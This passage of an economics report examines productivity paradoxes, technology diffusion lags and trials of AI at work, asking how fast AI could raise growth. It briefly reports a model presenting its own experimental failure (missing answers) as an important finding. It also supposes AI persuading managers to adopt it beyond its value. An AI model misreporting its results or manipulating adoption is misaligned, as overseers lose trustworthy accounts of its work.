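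Damron's figures also make the 1920s harder to explain. Even if every factory had switched during the decade and gained 9 per cent, that would explain only a small part of the decade's TFP growth of 5.3 per cent a year. Cotton mills may have benefited less than car plants, for example. Factories that already had motors may also have gained a second time when they moved to new buildings, but Damron's data don't record group drive and unit drive separately, so they can't show whether this happened. At the least, David and Wright were right not to attribute the growth to electricity alone.

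The timing is also in dispute. Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, use a statistical filter to separate lasting changes in growth from booms and slumps. For the United States, they date the lasting acceleration to between 1906 and 1924, and treat part of the 1920s surge as an ordinary boom. If they are right, electricity began to speed up productivity growth well before most factories had unit drive.

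They also compare other countries. Growth in output per worker sped up in British manufacturing in the late 1920s and 1930s, and in Japan after 1927, when electricity had spread further. In Germany it averaged 2.8 per cent a year from 1925 to 1938, hardly more than in the country's best periods before the First World War. So electrification usually went with faster growth, but didn't guarantee it.

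Countries that started later could move faster. Parliament set up Britain's Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s British factories had electrified about as fully as American ones. David and Wright think this was because British companies could copy a method that Americans had spent decades working out. Japan's switch to electricity was more complete than America's by 1930, partly because workshops that had never had a steam engine could mechanise with small motors.

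### Computers and the Solow paradox

Intel began selling the first commercial microprocessor in 1971. By the mid-1980s computers were common in American offices, but productivity growth was still poor. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and economists call this the Solow paradox.

The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated how much of the growth in US output per hour came from information technology, meaning computers, software and telecommunications equipment. This table uses their estimates as Crafts reports them, in percentage points a year.

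| Source of growth | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies using more information technology | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Efficiency gains in making it | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Total growth of output per hour | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

The contribution of everything else hardly changed, so information technology accounts for all of the acceleration after 1995. But it also accounts for half of the growth before 1990, when Solow couldn't see its effect. It was already adding 0.68 points a year, more than steam ever did in Britain. For Crafts, the real puzzle is why people had expected so much more. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) had already found that the early contribution was large by historical standards.

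By these figures, computers contributed more in 28 years than steam did in 150. Part of the difference arises because American statisticians count an increase in computers' speed as an increase in the quantity produced. Crafts roughly estimates that this adds a little under 0.2 percentage points a year to the computer figure. Without it, the two totals would be about equal, but computers would still have made their contribution about five times as fast as steam did.

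One weakness of this kind of accounting is that it assumes a company gets as much extra output from a computer as the computer costs to own. The method would therefore have credited companies with growth even for computers they never used. It also can't show whether companies reorganised their work well. Any gain from that would appear in the third row, where there is no sign of a surge, although some studies of individual companies suggest that the gains were substantial.

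US output per hour grew by close to 3 per cent a year during the surge from 1995 to 2004, but only about half as fast over the next 15 years. Kishtainy mentions two common explanations for slow growth in recent decades: weak demand after the financial crisis, and the economist Robert Gordon's argument that inventors have already made the easiest advances. The slowdown began several years before the 2008 crisis, so weak demand can't be the whole reason.

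Nine years at the higher rate made the economy about 14 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been, but did not permanently raise its growth rate. Steam's contribution also faded after 1870, and TFP growth in US factories fell back below 2 per cent a year after 1929.

### The productivity J-curve

Computers may also have done more than the statistics showed at the time. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that companies have to make large investments to get the most out of a new technology, and that statisticians miss many of them. If a company buys a $1 million machine, GDP counts it as investment, but if the company spends $1 million of its employees' time working out better routines, GDP mostly leaves out what they produce. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* explains that this can make an innovation appear to hurt productivity growth at first.

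Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. It buys new software, and ten of the workers spend two years redesigning its routines instead of making goods. In the third year they go back to their old jobs, and everybody produces 15 per cent more.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning routines | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, with the redesign counted at cost |
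|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | $115,000 | $115,000 |

Measured productivity first falls by 10 per cent and then rises by 28 per cent, roughly forming a J on a graph. Actual productivity is flat for two years and then rises by 15 per cent.

Even the 15 per cent slightly overstates technical progress, because the company spent $2 million on the redesign. If such an investment normally earns 10 per cent a year, $200,000 of the additional $1.5 million is an ordinary return on it. Statisticians who don't know about the investment will count that $200,000 as TFP. They therefore underestimate productivity growth while companies are investing and overestimate it afterwards.

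The J-curve means that a technology with poor early results may still raise productivity later. But those results are not evidence of a coming boom, because a company that spends two years on a useless redesign has exactly the same figures for years 1 and 2. The effect is also limited in size, because unmeasured investment lowers measured *growth* only while it is rising as a share of output. If American companies raised this investment from nothing to 3 per cent of GDP over three years, measured growth would be about 1 percentage point a year too low during that time. That could hide an ordinary productivity boom, but not growth of 20 per cent a year.

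### Which of these delays would AI have?

The three histories contain several different delays, and intelligence would have helped with some of them more than others.

| Cause of delay | Steam | Electricity | Computers | Could a superintelligence shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive or immature technology | Weak boilers, high coal use | Costly power, few networks, unsuitable machine tools | Early machines were costly and limited | Design, yes; building networks, less so |
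| Durable old equipment | Water wheels that still worked | Multi-storey mills full of shafting | Less important, since computers fit into existing offices | Only if the replacement is much better or cheaper |
| Learning and redesign | Theory of heat came late | New layouts, new skills | New routines | Yes, though people must still agree and adapt |

Much of the learning looks like work that AI could speed up. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and provide free engineers to install them, because buyers didn't know how to get the most out of electricity. The company had a limited number of engineers, whereas a superintelligence could advise every factory in the country at the same time, and whatever it learned in one would be available to the rest the next day. Britain's quick catch-up suggests that having a good example to follow can save a lot of time.

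AI could also make the dip in the J-curve smaller. If the software in the example designed the new routines itself and needed only two workers to help, measured output would fall by 2 per cent instead of 10. Offices also need no new buildings to use AI. It runs in distant data centres and reaches people through computers they already have, so most users can start with very little new equipment.

However, the history of unit drive, in which each tool has its own motor, suggests that practical obstacles delayed adoption more than a lack of good ideas did. Some engineers were already arguing for unit drive by 1895, and by 1904 most observers expected it to take over for nearly all large tools, but it became the usual method only after the First World War. Even with perfect advice, factory owners in 1904 would still have lacked cheap power, suitable lathes and a reason to tear down a profitable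 mill. A superintelligence would also have had to design better lathes and plan the power networks, and people would then have had to build them.

How long old equipment delays the spread of a new technology depends on how much the technology saves. Suppose an old factory spends $80 on labour and materials for each item it makes. A new factory would spend only $60, but its building and machines would add $30. The money spent on the old building is gone either way, so the owner compares $80 with $90 and keeps the old factory. If a better design cuts the new factory's running costs to $40, the total falls to $70 and it pays to replace the old factory at once. Electrification raised productivity by about 10 per cent in Damron's mills, which was rarely enough to justify replacing a working mill. A superintelligence that halved running costs would make many old factories worth replacing immediately.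 The limit would then be how fast builders and machine makers could work, as it is now for gas turbines.

Some of the delay in electrification came from politics rather than slow learning. American utilities couldn't build efficient regional networks until they had largely escaped regulation by individual towns. British engineers knew about large networks long before Parliament created the Central Electricity Board. Better plans might have shortened these disputes, but supporters of larger networks would still have had to persuade governments.

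The case for a shorter delay is strongest for work that people do at computers, where there is little old equipment to replace and much of the redesign is thinking. It is weaker for factories, hospitals and power networks. A delay of decades isn't inevitable there, but nothing in these histories shows that intelligence alone would have removed the past delays.

### What three famous cases can't show

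Economists study steam, electricity and computers because these technologies ended up changing the world. Cave and colleagues, who discuss several such cases, acknowledge that they chose to concentrate on the highest impacts, and they warn that the order of events doesn't show what caused what. Many other inventions started slowly and never amounted to much, but economists don't write about a productivity paradox for those. We therefore can't use these three histories to estimate how likely a technology with a slow start is to produce a surge later.

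The histories of steam, electricity and computers may also exaggerate the usual delay. Electricity and computers became famous among economists partly because their gains took so long to appear. A technology that spread quickly and raised productivity at once would have left no puzzle to explain. Data on many technologies are a better guide to typical adoption lags than these three cases.

Which technologies count as general-purpose is a matter of opinion. David and Wright note that some scholars include everything from the waterwheel to lasers, and they worry that history may not have been long enough for so many technological revolutions.

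The apparent shortening of delays from steam to computers depends on the start date chosen for each technology. Steam's main effect came about 80 years after Watt's engine, electricity's came about 40 years after the first generating stations, and the computer surge began 24 years after the microprocessor. But companies were selling computers in the early 1950s, and counting from then gives a delay of more than 40 years, no shorter than electricity's. The choice of start date matters for AI too. A 24-year delay from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put the surge in 2046, while the same delay from the first neural networks of the 1950s would have ended before 1990.

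## How fast technologies have spread, and cases of rapid change

In the largest datasets on the spread of technology, countries adopted a new technology an average of about four decades after its invention, though recent technologies took much less time. In a few cases, a product, an industry or a whole economy changed within years.

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries and found an average adoption lag of 45 years. In the earlier working paper, with data from 1820 to 2003, Comin and Hobijn (2008) put the average at 47 years. They also found that lags were, on average, 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented a decade later. Differences between technologies explain about three times as much of the variation in lags as differences between countries.

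Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extend this work to 31 technologies, including solar power, electric cars and mobile networks, in 139 countries. They find an average lag of 41 years. The table gives some of their estimates. "Intensity of use" compares the average country with rich countries once a technology has arrived.

| Technology | Starting date | Average lag | Intensity of use |
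|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years | 62% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years | 81% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years | 43% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years | 135% |

### How economists estimate a lag

Records of when a technology first reached a country are often missing, so economists infer the date from the way its use grew. Leaving out adjustments for the size and income of the economy, the equation is

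log of use = level + (trend × year) + b × log(years since the technology arrived)

The last term makes use grow fast at first and then more slowly. If b is 1, the term adds about 10 percentage points to annual growth when the technology has been in the country for 10 years, and 2 points when it has been there for 50. Comin and Hobijn estimate the trend and b from US data and assume both are the same everywhere. They then look for the arrival date that best fits each country's curve.

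The estimated adoption dates for steam and motor ships are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. These dates are inferred from how each country's fleet grew, not from when its first ship appeared. Japan had steamships well before 1901, but on average its fleet grew as if the technology had arrived then. The fit for Japan is poor because the Second World War destroyed almost all of its merchant fleet. Comin and Hobijn excluded nearly a third of the 1,278 curves because they implausibly implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention.

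The shortest recent lags partly reflect how researchers measure them. Fink and colleagues measure 4G's lag from its commercial launch, but they measure from a 1973 General Motors prototype for electric cars and from the first silicon cell for solar power. Their 4G data also end in 2023, so no country could have a lag of more than 14 years. Still, lags were getting shorter long before these measurement choices could matter much. They fell from 119 years for ships to 39 for cars, and Comin and Hobijn find almost the same rate of decline before and after 1950.

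### Arrival and use

A technology can reach a country quickly and still do little for its output. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) finds that over the past two centuries the gap between poor and rich countries has narrowed in how long they take to adopt new technologies, but widened in how intensively they use them. By the paper's fitted trend, non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 about 55 per cent as intensively as Western countries did, and one invented in 1983 about 24 per cent as intensively.

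Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times by 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a growth model, differences in the spread of technology account for about three-quarters of the increase. In the nineteenth century this was mostly because technologies reached non-Western countries late, and in the twentieth mostly because those countries used them less once they had them. Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain the lower use, which could come from bad roads, expensive credit or politicians protecting an older industry.

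*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, finds that within a typical technology, countries converge at about 4 per cent a year, fast enough to halve a gap in 17 years. This can be compatible with the seemingly opposite finding of Comin and Mestieri, who measure the gap that remains after countries have caught up. A country that starts late catches up quickly at first, while its adoption curve is still steep, and then settles at a lower level of use.

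### Why farmers waited for tractors

The tractor dates from 1892, but only 4 per cent of American farms had one in 1920, according to Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* (2025). Farms still had more than 26 million horses and mules, and tractors didn't spread quickly until after 1940. Economists used to consider this a clear case of slow adoption. One estimate for the Corn Belt in 1929 was that for every farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one but hadn't.

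Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that farmers weren't slow to adopt tractors. In their model, farmers can rent any machine, face no costs of learning or reorganising, and choose the cheapest way to work. The model still closely matches how tractors actually spread, because for a long time horses were often cheaper.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ploughing a field takes 20 hours of work and $4 of feed and other costs with horses, or 8 hours of work and $8 of fuel and rental with a tractor. Horses are slightly cheaper at a wage of 30 cents an hour ($10 against $10.40), but the tractor is cheaper at 60 cents ($12.80 against $16). Actual farm wages, after inflation, hardly changed between 1910 and 1930 and then fell by half by 1934. They doubled between 1940 and 1950, when farmers switched to tractors in large numbers.

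The average quality of tractors also more than doubled between 1920 and 1955 by Manuelli and Seshadri's index, while the price of a typical tractor rose only modestly. With wages fixed at their 1910 level, the model has about 30 per cent too few tractors in the late 1950s. If quality is fixed instead, it has far too few throughout.

Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's parameters to match the number of tractors in 1910 and 1960, so only the path between those years tests the model. They also take the slow improvement of tractors as given. A superintelligence could have sped up that improvement by designing something like a 1950 tractor in 1920, but it would have had less influence over wages. Low wages might also slow the adoption of robots if displaced office workers competed for manual jobs and pushed wages down, although wages for that work rise in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios.

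The model also depends on tractors and horses being close substitutes, and Manuelli and Seshadri estimate an elasticity of substitution of about 5.5 between them. The elasticity between *tasks* can still be well below one, because tractors and horses are two ways of doing the same task.

### Ninety years to replace the telephone operator

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and was redirecting his calls. AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978.

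AT&T had plenty of money, knew the technology well and made its own equipment, so neither ignorance nor lack of capital can explain the delay. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the first 30 years of it partly to immature switches and partly to how much of the company depended on operators. Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote the billing tickets and helped confused callers. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name, which they couldn't dial until AT&T added letters to the dial. Customers also needed new telephones, new directories and lessons in dialling.

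The other 60 years have a simpler explanation, which is that small towns had less need for automatic switching. A network with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, or about 500,000 for 1,000 subscribers and 5 billion for 100,000. Operators in big cities were overwhelmed, but one person could run a small town's switchboard well enough. By 1940, 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in Feigenbaum and Gross's sample had at least some automatic switching, compared with 7 per cent of those ranked below 500th. The last place to change was Santa Catalina Island in California, with about 2,000 people.

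The 90 years overstate the economic delay, because dial service had reached 60 per cent of AT&T's system by 1940 and the exchanges that came last had the least to gain. But AT&T still took 30 years to begin, which is a long time for a company with those advantages. Britain and Australia, which had state-owned telephone services, both started in 1912 and finished in 1976 and 1991 respectively, so American regulation probably wasn't the main cause of the delay.

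### Products that need few other changes

Feigenbaum and Gross contrast the telephone switch with hybrid corn, vaccines and antibiotics, which spread quickly because they fitted into what farmers and doctors already did. In the studies that Manuelli and Seshadri cite, most innovations took 15 to 30 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of their eventual use. Hybrid corn, which farmers could sow much like any other corn, took 4 to 12 years, depending on the place.

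The American rollout of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine was faster still. On 12 April 1955 researchers announced the results of a trial involving about 1.8 million children, and the government licensed the vaccine the same day. A charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, had already ordered $9 million worth, so manufacturers had doses ready. Doctors and nurses already knew how to give injections, and parents were desperate for a vaccine. Polio cases fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to under 6,000 in 1957.

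The haste also caused harm. Some batches from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, contained live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. The government had to pause the programme and tighten its supervision. A superintelligence might have found the manufacturing fault beforehand, but officials would still have had to decide how much checking was enough.

Much of the delay in spreading a technology can come before the first sale, as it did with genetically modified crops. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), from the United Nations agency for patents and other intellectual property, gives an average of 16.5 years from discovery to regulatory approval for these crops. Modified cotton then took about ten years to cover 80 per cent of cotton land in the United States, and five in South Africa, partly because approval there was simpler.

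### Mobile phones in poor countries

Sub-Saharan Africa had about 2 mobile subscriptions per 100 people in 2000 and about 45 in 2010. Very few households had a landline, so mobile phones had little competition. A phone company could cover a district with a few towers instead of wiring every house, and customers could buy a cheap handset and pay for calls in advance. Comin (2016) notes that mobile phones and the internet reached rich and poor countries only a few years apart.

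People then found uses for mobile phones that people in rich countries hadn't. M-Pesa, which began in Kenya in 2007, lets people send money by text message, and most Kenyan households were using it within a few years. Few of them had bank accounts, so it filled a large unmet need.

Fink and colleagues report that 4G use is 35 per cent more intensive in developing countries than in rich ones, but their measure counts everyone who lives within reach of a 4G network, whether or not they use it. They call the result compelling evidence of leapfrogging, in which a country skips an older technology. For mobile phones themselves, however, the average country's intensity of use is only 43 per cent of the rich countries' level. Access to the newest networks is also uneven. According to WIPO, 12 per cent of Africans had access to 5G in 2023, compared with 74 per cent of Europeans.

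### American industry in the Second World War

American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944. Car makers stopped producing for civilians in February 1942 and switched to tanks, engines and bombers. Liberty ships, the standard wartime cargo vessels, took about 230 days each to build at first, but typically about 40 by 1943. Total US output nearly doubled between 1939 and 1944, growing about 14 per cent a year on average, even though the US was already one of the world's richest economies.

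The most important reason was probably that a single customer, the government, would buy everything. It placed enormous orders, paid for many of the new factories and decided who got scarce steel and copper. That removed the risk that now makes turbine manufacturers reluctant to expand. The country also had decades of experience with mass production, so its engineers were mostly adapting methods they knew worked.

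Even so, conversion took time. Ford began work on its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941, struggled for a long time to get production going, and reached about one bomber an hour only in 1944. Shipbuilders also gave up some quality for speed, and many Liberty ships developed cracks in their hulls.

The 14 per cent is weaker evidence about productivity than it looks. More than a tenth of the workforce was still unemployed in 1939. By 1944 nearly everybody who wanted a job had one, millions of women had taken paid work and people were working longer hours, an increase in labour that an economy can make only once. Bombers also counted towards GDP at the price the government paid for them, while families at home were living with rationing.

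The wartime record is good evidence that existing factories can change what they make within two or three years if somebody guarantees the sales. A government that wanted data centres and power stations as badly as it had wanted bombers could probably get them much faster than at present. Voters would first have to accept the sacrifices, which they do much more readily during a war.

### Catch-up growth and the best national records

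The longest periods of very fast growth have come in countries that were catching up with richer ones. The table compares them with wartime America and with Guyana, where companies began pumping oil offshore in late 2019. The figures are rounded, and China's come from official statistics, which probably overstate its growth somewhat.

| Economy | Period | Average growth per year | Rise over the period |
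|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1955–73 | about 9% | about 5 times |
| South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore | 1960–95 | about 6% per person | nearly 8 times per person |
| China | 1978–2010 | about 10% | about 20 times |
| United States | 1939–44 | about 14% | 1.9 times |
| Guyana | 2019–24 | about 40% | more than 5 times |

Growth of about 10 per cent a year for three decades is therefore close to the best that any large economy has managed. Moll and Imas consider it unlikely that AI will raise growth to 10 per cent in the next 10 to 15 years, and even that would be only a third of the rate that counts as explosive.

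Guyana passed the threshold for explosive growth, but it has fewer than a million people. Foreign companies brought the drilling ships, engineers and money, and the rest of the world bought the oil. The world as a whole can't get investment, skills or demand from outside.

Catching up is easier than growing at the frontier because others have already found out what works. Suppose the richest countries grow by 2 per cent a year, and a poor country's income rises from 10 to 50 per cent of theirs in 30 years. The poor country has to grow by 7.6 per cent a year, of which about 5.5 points come from closing the gap. A country already at the frontier has no gap to close, so by this arithmetic it grows by only 2 per cent.

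Comin and Hobijn's data fit this account. Japan's income per person rose from 42 per cent of the average for today's industrialised countries in 1870 to 26 per cent above that average by 1980. It had been very late to adopt steamships, but it adopted oxygen furnaces for making steel five years sooner than other industrialised countries on average. South Korea and the other three "Tiger" economies often had longer adoption lags than sub-Saharan Africa for technologies invented before 1950, but their lags for later technologies were shorter than Latin America's.

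New technology wasn't the only source of this growth. Economists disagree about how much of the Tigers' success came from better technology and how much from saving heavily and buying more machines. All these countries also moved people from farms to factories and sold a lot abroad. A small exporter can multiply its sales without saturating the world market, so it largely avoids the falling demand that a worldwide AI boom would face.

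In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, the economist Matt Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about what these records imply for AI. Besiroglu, who also wrote *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* with Erdil, treats double-digit growth in East Asia as a precedent. Clancy replies that nobody thinks a sudden influx of intelligence caused that growth. He is right about the cause, but the precedent still shows that builders, officials and families can keep up with growth of about 10 per cent a year for decades, at least in countries that start out poor.

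A superintelligence might also put rich countries in a position like South Korea's in 1960. If it produced designs far better than anything in use, every economy would be a long way behind what was technically possible and could grow quickly by catching up. But South Korea could buy machines already running in Japan and hire engineers who had used them. Nobody would yet be selling the superintelligence's machines, and the first country to build them would have to find out whether they worked in a factory.

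### Software that reaches people through existing networks

ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022, according to WIPO, while the telegraph and the car took around four decades to spread that far. A chatbot can use existing networks, while an electric car needs charging stations. The adoption lag for any later AI system offered online could be close to zero, unless a government blocks it or its developer holds it back.

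The internet also arrived quickly, but the average country uses it less than half as intensively as rich countries do. Philip Tomei, who wrote the Arena Magazine essay, expects that even AI that can do all work as well as people will need further inventions before it changes much, because financial, legal and organisational systems aren't built to work with it. That seems likely at first, though a superintelligence could design many of those inventions itself.

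Besiroglu thinks companies would have to change less to use an AI system that could do everything a person does than they did to use earlier machines. AT&T's switches, for example, could connect calls but couldn't talk, so every customer had to learn to dial. A machine that could also answer callers, look up numbers and write the bills could have replaced the operator without any change to customers' telephones.

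A superintelligence might teach people to use it, redesign their work and apply for loans, but none of the 31 technologies in Fink and colleagues' data could do these things. The estimated lags combine the time people spent learning, building things and waiting for prices to fall. Because the data don't separate these, we can't subtract the learning time to estimate how long diffusion would take with a superintelligence. The histories of the tractor and the telephone switch suggest that the rest could still take a long time where the new method costs more than the old one, or where millions of people have to replace equipment.

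If AI could manage its own adoption, its spread would also be harder to interpret. Farmers bought tractors once they expected to save money, so rising sales were fairly good evidence that tractors were worth having. An AI system that could persuade managers to use it more might spread quickly through companies that gained little from it.

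## Experiments and tests of AI at work, and what they imply for whole economies

The most direct way to find out whether AI helps people work is to give it to some workers and not others, then compare what they produce. Several teams of economists did this before 2025. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave some of its customer-support agents an AI assistant months before others. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang asked a group of professionals to write short documents and gave a random half of them ChatGPT. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a similar trial with management consultants, and Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues ran three with programmers.

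| Work | Sample | Effect of AI | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | about 5,200 agents | 15% more problems solved per hour | New and less skilled agents |
| Writing | 453 professionals | 40% less time, with better results | Weaker writers |
| Consulting | 758 consultants | 12% more tasks, each 25% faster | Below-average consultants |
| Programming | 4,867 developers | 26% more tasks completed | Less experienced developers |

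These tools are now obsolete, so the sizes of the effects are mostly of historical interest, and the last column is more useful. The support assistant had learned from the conversations of the company's best agents, so it could teach a newcomer a lot but an expert very little. A system better than the best agent could teach everybody something, so there is no reason to expect the same pattern from it.

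Dell'Acqua and colleagues also included a business problem that they chose because the AI tended to get it wrong. Consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it than those who worked without it. The same tool helped or hurt depending on the task, and the consultants couldn't easily tell which kind of task they had.

### Experienced programmers

The best-known negative result comes from METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 per cent faster.

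METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools that can work on a task for a while by themselves. It included 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning programmers took 18 per cent less time (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new ones took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero (METR 2026).

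METR doesn't trust these numbers, because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on seven of them and eight hours on the other three, so it saves 31 of the 100 hours. If the programmer submits only the first seven, the trial measures a saving of 10 per cent. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason, but can't say by how much. The problem gets worse as the tools improve.

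Some programmers also ran an AI agent on one task while they worked on another, which makes it hard to measure how long each task took.

Surveys avoid these problems, but people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had made them about three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. The two can differ because AI makes it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, in the middle of the period when METR's first trial measured a slowdown. The respondents weren't the same 16 people, but that trial had found that its participants thought AI made them faster when it had slowed them down. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest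 gains of any group in the survey.

Company records give a third kind of evidence. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data that the software company Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers were still producing more in May 2026, but the time their colleagues spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of failures per change had all grown several times faster than output. Because this was not a trial, something other than AI may have contributed to these increases, such as a rush to release products.

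### AI that does the whole project

None of these studies tested whether AI could do the work alone. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that in *Remote Labor Index*, using real freelance projects such as product animations, floor plans and data analysis. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the 240 projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the standard as work a paying client would accept.

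The best agent met that standard for 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. The table combines the July 2026 results that Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* with those in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Date | Model | Projects at least as good as the professional's |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
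| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

That is a rise from about 6 projects to about 99 in 13 months.

The value of a 41 per cent success rate depends on how easily the client can recognise the failures. Suppose an attempt by AI costs $20, and a client who rejects the result hires a freelancer for $600. The next table gives the average cost of a project, including the time the client spends checking.

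| AI success rate | If checking costs $60 | If checking costs $240 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $665 | $845 |
| 16.1% | $583 | $763 |
| 41.3% | $432 | $612 |
| 80% | $200 | $380 |

On work that is quick to check, such as a picture of a ring, AI went from wasting clients' money to saving them 28 per cent in about a year. For work that is harder to check, such as the wiring plan for a building, clients should still go straight to a freelancer. Missing a mistake in a wiring plan costs the client more than $600.

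### Why no model passed Epoch AI's test

Epoch AI tested AI on its own work and got a much less impressive result. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research project design. Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt with no human help.

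Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that in October the two best models met 65 per cent of the task requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It limited their output so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Checking for such mistakes can take as long as doing the work.

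In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models, and again none met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt.

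A model can meet 82 per cent of the requirements and pass no tasks because, as in the O-ring model, passing a task means meeting every requirement. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 65 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten only 1.3 per cent of the time. Its chance of meeting all ten rises to 14 per cent when the rate for each requirement is 82 per cent, to 60 per cent when the rate is 95 per cent, and to 90 per cent when it is 99 per cent. Mistakes in real work aren't independent, so these figures are only a guide, but a long period of failure could end quite suddenly as models become more reliable.

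Another test shows the same gap between doing parts of a task and completing it. Clark describes OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 computer tasks that mostly involve several programs and take a person about 1.6 hours each. In mid-2026 the best model earned 55 per cent of the available marks but completed only 21 per cent of the tasks. On the original OSWorld, where the typical task took two minutes, the best scores had risen from about 30 per cent to about 75 per cent in a year.

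The results of the Remote Labor Index and Epoch's test conflict less than they seem to, because the two cover different kinds of work. A freelance client describes the job in writing and supplies the files, while an Epoch researcher has to decide which question is worth asking, notice when a result makes no sense, and draw on knowledge that often isn't in any brief. In February, Brand and Burnham (2026) made this point about the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expected better scores to go with real usefulness, but thought the tasks were too self-contained for even a high score to mean that AI could take over whole professions.

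Epoch's result also slightly understates what AI can do. Its researchers dropped a chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks once AI can do them biases the test towards failure. The 11 tasks also all come from one research organisation, so they can't represent office work in general.

### From a faster task to a more productive worker

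Even a task that AI does perfectly is only part of somebody's job. If a task takes up a fraction s of the working week and AI makes it k times as fast, the worker gets through

1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

times as much work. A programmer who spends 30 per cent of the week writing code, and writes it three times as fast, gets 1.25 times as much done. Now let the extra code double the time spent on reviews, from 10 to 20 per cent of the old week. The gain drops from 25 to 11 per cent.

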